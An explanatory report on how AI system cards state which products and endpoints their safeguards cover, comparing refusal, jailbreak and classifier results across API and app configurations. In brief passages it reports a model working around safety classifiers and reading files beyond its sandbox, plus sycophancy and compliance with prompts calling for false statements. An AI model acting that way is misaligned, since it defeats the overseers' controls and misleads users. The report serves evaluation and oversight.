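# How AI system cards state which products and endpoints their safeguard claims cover

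## What a system card is and why a safeguard may cover only some products

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how staff and outside testers examined it, what risks they found and which safeguards are in force. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, counts ordinary users, policymakers, safety researchers, journalists and business customers among the readers, and notes that companies control the content of the cards about their own systems.

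A system card usually covers one model or a small family of models, but people can reach a model through a chat app, a programming interface, a company contract, or another firm's cloud. Some safeguards are part of the model and apply however people reach it. Others are separate programs or staff procedures that a company has to keep running, and they protect only the traffic that passes through them. A statement that "the model" has a certain protection can therefore be true of only some products.

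### The documents

Model cards came before system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every trained model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, out-of-scope uses and test results for different groups of people. Its examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) shifted the focus from a single model to the product around it, on the grounds that the same image classifier does different work in a tool that flags harmful posts and in one that recommends posts. OpenAI adopted the name for its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) and stated in a footnote that the "system" included use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

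Companies have never used the terms "model card" and "system card" consistently. Samadi notes that Google DeepMind often publishes "model cards" that contain much of what its competitors put in system cards. OpenAI does distinguish between the two. When it released two models for anyone to download in August 2025, it called the accompanying document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build and maintain the systems in which the models ran (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

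System cards have also grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. It appeared on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The rest of this report uses these two cards as its main examples.

A safety framework report applies a developer's written safety policy to actual models and states whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The large developers' policies define levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level requires. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic publishes its "risk reports" on their own schedule. Each covers all of the company's models, and the system card for a new model then records what has changed since the last report. OpenAI writes an internal Safeguards Report for its leadership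 and prints a public summary in the system card, leaving out details that could help attackers. An OpenAI system card can thus contain both test results for a model and a conclusion about the whole service around it.

### Four ways to reach a model

A first-party app is a product that the developer runs for end users, such as ChatGPT or claude.ai. The developer controls nearly everything in the app, including the instructions the model receives, the filters around it and the user's account.

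The developer API is a programming interface that lets other companies build the model into their own software, which places them between the model's provider and the end user. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) distinguishes the software developers who hold API accounts from their end users, and OpenAI concedes there that it can be hard to tell which of the two is trying to extract harmful information.

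An enterprise plan is a contract that gives an organisation's staff access to the app, the API or both. It differs from other access more in its terms than in its technical path. Those terms may cover how long the provider keeps data and which extra products come with the plan.

An endpoint is an address to which software sends requests, and one API can have several. A cloud-partner endpoint is one through which another company sells access to the model on its own cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

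A developer can release a model through some channels before others. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

### Layers of protection

Developers protect a model with layers of safeguards, so that if a request gets past one, another may still stop it. Whether a layer covers every way of accessing the model depends on where it is. It may be in the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up the model, or in a service that someone operates around them.

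A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, or to answer them only in general terms. These trained refusals are stored in the model's weights, so they are present in every product that uses those weights. In biology, OpenAI trained its GPT-5 reasoning models to refuse all requests for help with weaponisation and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. OpenAI tested the main reasoning model on difficult prompts from specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who had been trying to break it, and training alone produced a safe answer in 92.1% of cases. OpenAI relies on the other layers of safeguards for the rest.

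OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. The capacity to refuse more is in the model's weights, but a service has to assess the accounts and turn on the stricter boundary.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a product gives the model before the user's first message. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps put one at the start of every conversation, and updates to it do not apply to the Claude API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts* page. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did over the API with no system prompt, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Anthropic also found an improvement on claude.ai with its later September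 2026 model. A company that builds on the API writes its own instructions and may include none about safety.

Classifiers are separate programs that score requests, answers or the model's internal activity and can trigger a block. They run only where someone has installed them. For GPT-5, OpenAI described a two-stage system that checks user messages, calls to outside tools and the final output. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of biological threat the answer falls into, if any, and therefore whether the user may see it.

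In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours trying to get around the model's safeguards through the API and reported 46 possible successes. OpenAI judged that three of these contained specific information of practical use for weapons development, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. Protection in those cases came from the monitor rather than from training, so it applies only where the monitor is running.

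A developer can also change a classifier after releasing the model, so a system card's description of the classifier can go out of date while its description of the weights stays accurate. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update to the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which it had already released. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which the service passes a request to a less capable model, by about 85% across the company's product surfaces.

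Account enforcement means warning, restricting or banning people who misuse a model, which requires linking their conversations to an account. For GPT-5, OpenAI combined automated scanning with review by human experts, took measures against banned users who return under new accounts, and reserved the option of notifying the police in extreme cases. On the API, it introduced a field where developers can provide an identifier for each end user. This lets OpenAI cut off one end user when it would otherwise see only the developer's account.

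Vetted access works in the opposite direction, by lifting restrictions for people whom the developer has checked. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with some of them relaxed, to vetted individuals and organisations. The protection for everyone else consists in keeping the more permissive configuration out of general reach, and nothing in the weights does that. (A configuration is a model together with the prompt, safeguards and settings in force.)

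The table sets out what each layer needs in order to work on each route. Individual developers' arrangements vary.

| Layer | Where it sits | First-party app | Developer API | Enterprise plan | Cloud-partner endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Weights | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| System prompt | Product | The model's developer writes it | The customer writes it or omits it | Depends on whether staff use the app or the API | The customer writes it or omits it |
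| Classifiers and monitors | Service | The developer must run them | The developer must run them | The developer must run them; contract terms may matter | The developer or the cloud company must run them |
| Account enforcement | Service | Acts on the user | Acts on the customer, and on end users if the customer identifies them | Acts on the organisation or its staff | Needs account information from the cloud company |
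| Vetted access | Service | The developer checks who qualifies | The developer checks who qualifies | The developer checks who qualifies | The developer and the cloud company must agree on who qualifies |

Models that anyone can download are the extreme case, because they may run without any service from the developer. Once OpenAI makes a model's weights public, it cannot add safeguards or revoke access, and businesses that want the protections in OpenAI's own products have to rebuild them. OpenAI states on a help page that it does not receive the data people send to copies they host themselves, unless they choose to share it or use one of its managed hosting partners. Without that data, it cannot monitor how people use the model, and it has no accounts to ban. A determined attacker can also retrain the model to remove the refusals it learned in training.

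### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model without specifying the setting in which it operates. Their main example is a phishing email, which may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The text is ordinary, and the harmful content is on the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. A model therefore could not reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write legitimate ones.

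They extend the point to biology, where most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about general laboratory work, and to disinformation, where a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also see an advantage in services that can monitor queries, because an investigator reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has far more information than a model judging a single request. They propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

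Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual imagery of children, where training the model to refuse makes sense. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that these exceptions call for a weaker slogan, because some interventions work best on the model and others on the system or the setting, and a blanket statement either way does not help anyone choose. Safety engineers have terms for the same division. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" for the traditional practice of assessing a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car with its roads and speed limits. They use "upstream" for work on factors that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make a bomb.

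Findings about a model's dangerous capabilities apply wherever the model runs. Before releasing its downloadable models, OpenAI retrained the larger one as an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. If that finding is right, it holds on every computer that runs the weights, with or without a filter. The same is true when a model is found to have a dangerous ability. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. Anyone who hosts Astra therefore has to contain that ability, though the tools and access needed to use it depend on the product.

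The biological part of the 2024 essay has held up less well than the phishing example. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the relevant information was readily available on the internet. As a precaution, Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. This makes what is in the weights more important, but the weights are still not a sufficient defence. Anthropic relies on classifiers, access controls and other measures that someone has to operate.

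A system card's claims about a model's capabilities and trained behaviour apply however the model is accessed, though its refusal rate may change with the system prompt. Claims about classifiers, monitoring, bans and vetting apply to a particular service, so the card needs to state which one.

### Three forms of scope statement

A scope statement is any wording that specifies which products, endpoints or customers a safeguard applies to. It can take three forms, shown here with invented examples.

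- Named endpoints: "The classifier screens requests in our chat app and on our API, but not on partner clouds." Customers can look up their own route and find out whether the safeguard applies to them.
- A general phrase: "Our monitors cover all traffic." This sounds complete, but its meaning depends on what the developer counts as traffic. OpenAI used wording of this kind when it wrote that its system-level protections covered "100%" of production traffic for three named GPT-5 models. A customer of a partner cloud would need to know whether requests sent there count as OpenAI's production traffic.
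- Silence: "New classifiers block requests for help with biological weapons." The developer describes the safeguard and leaves out where it runs. With a trained refusal the omission costs little, since the behaviour is in the weights. With a classifier, the reader cannot tell whether it runs on every route or only in the developer's own app.

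## Which versions and products a single card describes

Most scope statements begin with the name of a model, and in both of the September 2026 cards the name covers more than one thing. Anthropic gave two names to a single set of weights. OpenAI published a card for one model and within a month added two more models and a line of agents to it. Readers need to know what a name refers to before they can tell where a safeguard applies. The name's meaning may differ between chapters of the same card or change when the company edits the card.

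### Two names for one set of weights

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the two as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. They do share the same weights. But the review also suggests that Mythos has no external safeguards, and Anthropic's own descriptions differ on this point.

The card's summary describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The introduction specifies that vetted life-science users could have the biology safeguards relaxed at release, and that Anthropic planned to do the same with the cybersecurity safeguards for vetted security users "in the near future". One page later, a section on test methods describes Mythos as having "no safeguards".

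The chapter on harmful requests uses the two names differently from the introduction. Anthropic ran the tests in that chapter without its production safeguards, and it uses the names interchangeably unless it specifies otherwise. Where it distinguishes them, Mythos means the model on the API with no system prompt, and Fable means the model on claude.ai with a near-final version of the app's prompt. The classifiers that define Fable in the introduction were off in both cases.

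The chapter on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend, describes another configuration of Mythos. For one automated audit, Anthropic ran the model with every classifier except those for cybersecurity, which resembles the access it was planning for security users. According to the introduction, the life-science users who could get Mythos at release received it with the biology safeguards relaxed and the cybersecurity ones still in force.

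The phrase "no safeguards" is ambiguous. In the same section on methods, Anthropic also applies it to a "helpful-only" version, a test variant with much less of the training that teaches a model to refuse. In a simulated social-media environment, the helpful-only variant carried out deceptive political campaigns when told to, while the fully trained model refused. Mythos "without safeguards" therefore still has its trained refusals but lacks some or all of the classifiers, depending on the chapter.

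Customers should rely on the introduction to learn what Mythos access includes, because Anthropic lists there the safeguards it relaxes and the programme under which it relaxes each one. The line about "no safeguards" describes how the company set up its tests.

Anthropic has also mixed up the names in its own cards. Two days after publishing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the capabilities chapter. In the summary of the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers during internal use, and that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 read files beyond its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In the alignment chapter, it attributes both incidents to Fable 5.1. The model's tendencies are the same under either name, but the name is also supposed to indicate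 which safeguards were running, and readers can't determine that for these two incidents.

That information matters most when a classifier can route a request to another model. Anthropic reports that in one coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. In that test, "Fable 5.1" refers to a service in which the new model answered few of the requests. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 can also have different capability scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks that includes computational biology, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, each with a standard error of at most two points. Fallback to another model is a likely cause. Anthropic had written of the previous pair that Fable matched Mythos when the classifiers did not fire and matched Opus 4.8 when they did.

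### Whether each section states its configuration

Anthropic says in the card's introduction that each section "states which configuration of the model it evaluated", and every results chapter does contain such a sentence. The table lists these sentences beside the tests that follow them.

| Chapter | Configuration stated for the chapter | What the tests used |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Final version of Mythos 5.1 | The final version for automated tests on novel weapons; an earlier helpful-only version for most expert testing and several scores on known weapons |
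| Cybersecurity | Mythos 5.1 on the API, safeguards off | That configuration for capabilities; Fable 5.1 with its classifiers for tests of the safeguards |
| Harmful requests | Either name, without production safeguards | The API with no system prompt and, for most tests, claude.ai with one |
| Agentic safety | Either name, without production safeguards | Mythos 5.1 with a coding product's system prompt in one test; Fable 5.1 with classifiers and fallback in others |
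| Alignment | Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1, unless otherwise specified | Mostly Mythos 5.1 with varied prompts and tools; Fable 5.1 for internal monitoring |
| Model welfare | Final version of Mythos 5.1 | That version, along with records from training and trial conversations on claude.ai and Claude Code |
| Capabilities | Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | Usually one named model in each subsection; a shared column in the summary table |

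Anthropic formally keeps the promise, but several of its sentences about whole chapters are too broad. The cybersecurity chapter is the mildest case. Anthropic writes that all the results below come from Mythos with safeguards off, but then reports tests of Fable's classifiers, which could not have been run with safeguards off. Anthropic clearly names Fable in the later subsections, so an attentive reader will not be misled.

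In the chapter on catastrophic risk, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. But a few pages later, it explains that it took some scores from an earlier version with the refusal training removed, because refusals would have lowered them. This is a sensible way to measure what a model could do if misused, but those scores describe a model that no customer can reach through any product.

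In the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic breaks its own rule of labeling API results Mythos and claude.ai results Fable. Most of the tables put both results in a row for Fable 5.1. The tables on election integrity put both in a row for Mythos 5.1, with a note under one of them that the claude.ai figure came from Fable. The column headings always identify the route correctly, so readers can rely on them instead of the row names.

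The chapter on agentic safety, which covers models that act through tools, repeats the rule that "Mythos" means the API without a system prompt. But its first test reports results for Mythos 5.1 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with that product's system prompt. This set-up contradicts the chapter's definition, though Anthropic states it next to the results.

Anthropic is most explicit about products in the alignment chapter, where it says its testing centres on the model itself, under a variety of prompts and tools, rather than on the Claude app, Claude Code or the agent product Claude Cowork. It adds that it does not focus on differences caused by changes to those apps or by safeguards outside the model. The alignment results are therefore evidence about the model's weights and do not describe any one product.

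For almost every result in the card, a reader can find out what Anthropic tested by checking the description of the individual test, the column headings and the captions. The name in the row, or in the sentence that reports the result, is not enough on its own.

### Several products in one card

The title of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card names only Astra, but the card now covers other products too. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026 for that one model. According to its change log, OpenAI added an appendix on the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and another a week later on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

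What a reader has to open depends on the product:

- For Astra, the main body is the starting point. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September, however, and put Astra's results on the new versions in the Sol and Luna appendix.
- For Sol and Luna, the reader needs the appendix and then a second document, because OpenAI describes their safeguards by reference to the card for GPT-5.6, an earlier generation.
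- For dots, the main body covers the underlying model, and the appendix covers the agent built on it.

Findings about Astra's trained behaviour also apply to dots, although an agent that runs all the time may encounter situations that chat tests do not cover.

It is harder to tell which safeguard claims cover Sol and Luna. In the main body, OpenAI makes its strongest claims about Astra by name. Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework, and the company added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of the model's external work with tools. Neither claim extends to Sol or Luna, and the fact that they appear in the same document is not evidence that the same monitoring covers them. Referring to the GPT-5.6 card avoids repetition if the safeguards are the same, but the reader must then follow two documents, either of which OpenAI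 may revise.

Parts of the main body concern ChatGPT more than the model. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits on matters such as romantic roleplay and age-restricted goods when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. It also added protections around the model, including reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions and tools for parents. It tested teenage safety with protections for minors in place. A company that builds a homework app on the API gets a model with this training, but it cannot infer from this passage that its users will get break reminders or parental controls.

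Keeping related products in one card helps readers because they have a single address to check and OpenAI dates each addition. But anyone who searches for a card named after Sol, Luna or dots may conclude that none exists.

The GPT-5 card of August 2025 covered several models from the start. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "a unified system" with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and signs of what the user wanted, such as a request to think hard. Once users reached a usage limit, smaller versions of each model took over.

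In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" meant a changing mixture of models, but developers using the API chose one model and accessed it directly. They could choose the reasoning model, a smaller "mini" version or an even smaller "nano" version made for developers. ChatGPT also had a "pro" setting that gave the reasoning model extra computation while it answered.

OpenAI gave each model its own label and reported its results under that label. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the reasoning model answered 55% correctly without web access, compared with 46% for the fast model and 11% for the nano version. OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT browsed the web by default while many API requests did not, so the same model could be more reliable in one product than in another.

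The card gives less evidence for some versions than for others. It concentrates on the main fast model and the main reasoning model, with results for the rest in an appendix. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for the pro setting. It explained in the card that pro was the same reasoning model with more computation and that the existing results were "strong proxies". That assumption is reasonable for trained refusals, which are in the weights, but less secure for anything that depends on how well the model performs, because the pro setting was meant to improve performance.

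### How a card goes out of date

Companies revise their cards when safeguards change, and also to correct mistakes. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical evaluations, nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic took sixteen days to correct a sentence in the Fable 5 summary that described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", when the chapter it summarised said "very low". Readers who had saved only the original summary would need the change log to learn that its conclusion was wrong.

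A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI warns in both of its cards that the figures it gives for older models, for comparison with a new one, may come from later versions than those it first released. In the GPT-5 card, for example, OpenAI describes how GPT-4o became sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users, after an update in 2025. The company withdrew the new version and changed the system prompt of the version that remained, so people using "GPT-4o" that spring got different weights and instructions at different times.

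The fastest change to a safeguard came with Claude Fable 5. Its card, dated 9 June 2026, first described limits, hidden from users, on requests about developing frontier AI models. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced those limits with a classifier that passes such requests to a Claude Opus model, and had rewritten the card to match.

Anthropic set such limits because Fable might help other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that the developers most willing to break the terms were the ones it most needed to stop, and that a classifier could stop them. It said the classifiers targeted narrow work, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them, and should not affect the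 vast majority of AI research.

The main objection to a hidden limit is that people who trigger it by mistake have no way to know. This was a practical concern with Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner and would make its classifiers more precise later, so some legitimate researchers were likely to trigger them. Anthropic also kept a section in the card on a different criticism of the first version, which concerns the welfare of the model, though the model may or may not have interests of its own.

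Anthropic responded by changing the mechanism, and noted in the change log that the limits were no longer "different in nature" from Fable's other safeguards. The web, desktop and mobile apps now show users which model handled their request. The main API blocks the request and returns a reason, and developers can choose to have another model answer instead. This meets the objection about secrecy, but the restriction remains, and how often it affects ordinary research is still an open question.

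In the change log, Anthropic lists the sections it altered and mentions removing a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, but it does not reprint the old wording. Anyone who wants to know exactly what the company told customers on launch day needs a copy saved before 11 June. This safeguard ran for only two days, but the same practice would apply to one that had run for a year.

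The restriction on AI development continued in the next model, Fable 5.1, but it is easier to miss in that model's card. In the introduction, Anthropic gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields. It mentions classifiers for AI research and development in the alignment chapter, where it remarks that they send requests to Claude Opus 5. The fallback models also changed. Anthropic wrote in the June card that flagged requests would go to "the most recent Claude Opus model", which was then Opus 4.8. By September, Opus 5 was available and handled flagged requests about biology and AI development, but those about cybersecurity still went to Opus 4.8. A customer who had read only the June card would have expected all of them to go to Opus 5.

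### Releases without a card of their own

Some models and versions never get a separate card. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it publishes a card with each "major model release", which allows for minor releases without one. In September, it wrote that it publishes one "alongside each model release", without limiting this to major releases.

Both versions of the rule apply only when a company releases a model, so they don't cover models used only internally. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes two such models, "Model 1" and "Model 2", which the company has no plans to release to the public. A risk report can thus include systems that will never have a system card.

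OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a separate system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. A model that does not advance what AI can do is less likely to bring new dangers. But developers cannot tell from this explanation which classifiers and monitors surround the model on the API, since a less capable model may have the same protections as its predecessor, or fewer.

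## Which configuration produced the refusal and robustness scores

A refusal score depends on the model's instructions during the test and on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the instructions matter. The company gave the same weights the same harmful requests over the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai with the app's prompt. Fable 5.1 failed about eleven times as often over the API.

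### The same requests over the API and in the app

The test consists of single requests that are clearly harmful or clearly against Anthropic's usage policy. They cover 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic reports the share of responses that did not help with the requested harm, so a model can pass by refusing or by steering the conversation somewhere safe. Nearly all the scores are above 95%, so the table gives failure rates (100% minus the published score) to make the differences easier to see.

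| Model | Harmless, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Failures, API | Failures, claude.ai | API failures per claude.ai failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 5.33% | 0.47% | 11.3 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 3.66% | 1.46% | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 3.33% | 0.80% | 4.2 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 3.06% | 0.46% | 6.7 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered there | 2.91% | – | – |

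Out of 1,000 such requests, Fable 5.1 would fail on about 53 over the API and about 5 on claude.ai. Small changes in the lower number greatly affect the ratio of the two failure counts. At the extremes of both of Anthropic's margins of error, the ratio could be as low as 8 or as high as 16.

The models' ranking on handling harmful requests also changes with the setting. Fable 5.1 comes last of the five models on the API, behind Opus 5. On claude.ai, it is second of four, nearly tied with Fable 5, and Opus 5 is last.

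Most of the API gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in this test came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, framed as harm reduction. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many answers as failures even though they actively discouraged drug use, so the 5.33% is not the share of requests that produced dangerous help.

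The app's prompt slightly increases needless refusals. On a matching set of sensitive but legitimate requests, Fable 5.1 refused none over the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. Per 1,000 requests of each kind, the prompt prevented about 49 failures and caused about 3 needless refusals. That is a good tradeoff for a consumer app, but a company whose users are pharmacists might judge it differently.

Long conversations reveal more than single requests do. In Anthropic's longer tests, policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user over several turns. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Each subject has its own grading rules, so readers can compare the two settings in the rows below, but not one subject with another.

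| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety, single requests | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, conversations | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Disordered eating, single requests | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Election integrity, single requests | 99.67% | 100% |
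| Election integrity, conversations | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The largest difference is in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the model fell short in 40% of cases over the API and 6% on claude.ai. The error margins are wide but do not overlap. But single-request scores on the same subject differ by less than one point between the two.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic wrote the claude.ai prompt with this model's faults in mind. The company's experts had noticed that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, so before launch it added instructions that steer Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. Anthropic says this partly fixed the problem, and it encourages developers on the API to add comparable protections. They can read and adapt the claude.ai prompt, which is public, but the API doesn't apply it automatically.

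The app's prompt improved answers about self-harm but did not improve answers about elections. Fable 5.1 scored two points lower on claude.ai than on the API, which is within the margin of error, and Sonnet 5 scored four points lower. In October summaries of its newer models, Anthropic (2026) reports a similar pattern for two small models on the same kind of conversation. Haiku 5.5 scored 99% on the API and 98% on claude.ai, and its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, scored 93% on the API and 87% on claude.ai.

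### Businesses that write their own prompt

The API column reports scores for the model with no system prompt, and the claude.ai column reports scores for the model with Anthropic's consumer system prompt. Neither column covers a business that builds on the API with its own system prompt. A bank's customer-service assistant, for example, would have several paragraphs about accounts and card payments, and Anthropic has not measured how such a prompt affects refusals.

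Such a product may not fall between the two scores, because other findings in the card suggest that a customer's prompt can make the model less careful. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that called for deliberately false statements, when it judged the harm to be low. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In tests on violent extremism, reviewers found it slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when a request was framed as an academic or historical exercise. None of these results is a refusal rate under a business prompt, but they make it unsafe to treat the API score as the worst case.

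A business whose product serves minors has particular reason to check which configuration produced the scores. Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults, so the claude.ai scores come from an app that minors are not allowed to use. Minors may use Claude only through other companies' products, and Anthropic's usage policy requires those companies to add safeguards.

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 in Claude Code with a third system prompt, the product's standard one, and its standard tools. The model refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of permitted ones. The company used 61 requests of each kind and ran each ten times. When the model operated a computer through its screen or command line, it refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks. The requests differ from those in the chat tests, so the lower scores cannot be attributed to the product's prompt, but they do mean that readers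 should not assume a chat score applies to an agent.

All of these results leave out production safeguards. For the chat tests, Anthropic lists these as real-time probes and offline monitoring and investigation. A harmful answer that counts as a failure in the test might therefore never reach a user in the live product. Anthropic writes that its layered safeguards helped reduce the model's weaknesses in API conversations, and that classifiers reduced the technical help the model gave in one set of child-safety tests. It does not give a combined failure rate for either route, so readers can't tell how large these reductions were.

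### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also runs most of its refusal tests without production safeguards. Its main set, Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. OpenAI built it around cases its existing models were not yet handling well and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The score is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these tests.

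The jailbreak tests use prompts designed to get past the model's refusal training. OpenAI ran them on the main model directly and states that they cover "only" one layer of its protections. One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of these prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, which helps to show whether Astra had learned a general skill or just the attacks it had seen. In the other test, the attacker adapts over several turns. The model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help on every attempt, so the score falls as the number of attempts rises.

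In a separate article on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better training, so the result presumably describes the model without its classifiers. Some of the difference may come from how such tests are made. OpenAI notes in the card that the prompts in its fixed set came from models instructed to defeat earlier versions of GPT, and that lower scores for those versions are expected.

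OpenAI switched some protections on in two places. For self-harm and violence, it tested conversations in which no single message reveals harmful intent, then reran them with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra improved on its predecessor in every set. Safety context requires linking conversations from the same person. On the API, that may depend on whether the customer identifies its end users to OpenAI, so the result could be harder to reproduce there than in ChatGPT.

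The other exception is the tests for users under 18, which were run with the protections on. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These scores apply to teenagers whom the service has recognised as under 18, and a 15-year-old whom it mistakes for an adult may get different answers.

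Anthropic labels its chat results by product, with one column for the API and another for claude.ai. Readers can compare the two products, although both were tested without the classifiers. OpenAI labels the tests described here by which protections were on. Readers can learn what a protection contributes, but must then find out whether it runs in the product they use.

The configuration also includes how much reasoning a model does before it answers. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available in its products, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice suits its purpose, but the safety and capability scores come from different reasoning settings.

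### What a test of the bare model can show

Testing a model without its safeguards is useful because a developer cannot tell how good the trained refusals are if a classifier has already blocked the difficult requests. OpenAI says it tests this way to make sure the model's underlying behaviour meets the company's safety standard. The score also still describes the model's own behaviour if a later version of the classifier is weaker or a customer's contract removes it.

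Testing with every safeguard on can also mix results from two models, because some requests may fall back to a lesser one. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and that even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered. On one coding benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. These were capability tests, but anyone running safety tests on the public service would face the same difficulty.

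Readers cannot calculate a product's failure rate from the model's score without the classifier, even if they know what share of harmful requests the classifier stops. Suppose a classifier stops 90% of harmful requests and the model alone fails on 5.33% of them. If their errors are independent, about 0.53% of harmful requests get a harmful answer. If the classifier misses every request that the model fails on, the figure stays at 5.33%. A disguised request might well get past both, so the true figure is likely to be somewhere in between, and only a test of the two together can measure it.

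### Tests with the safeguards on

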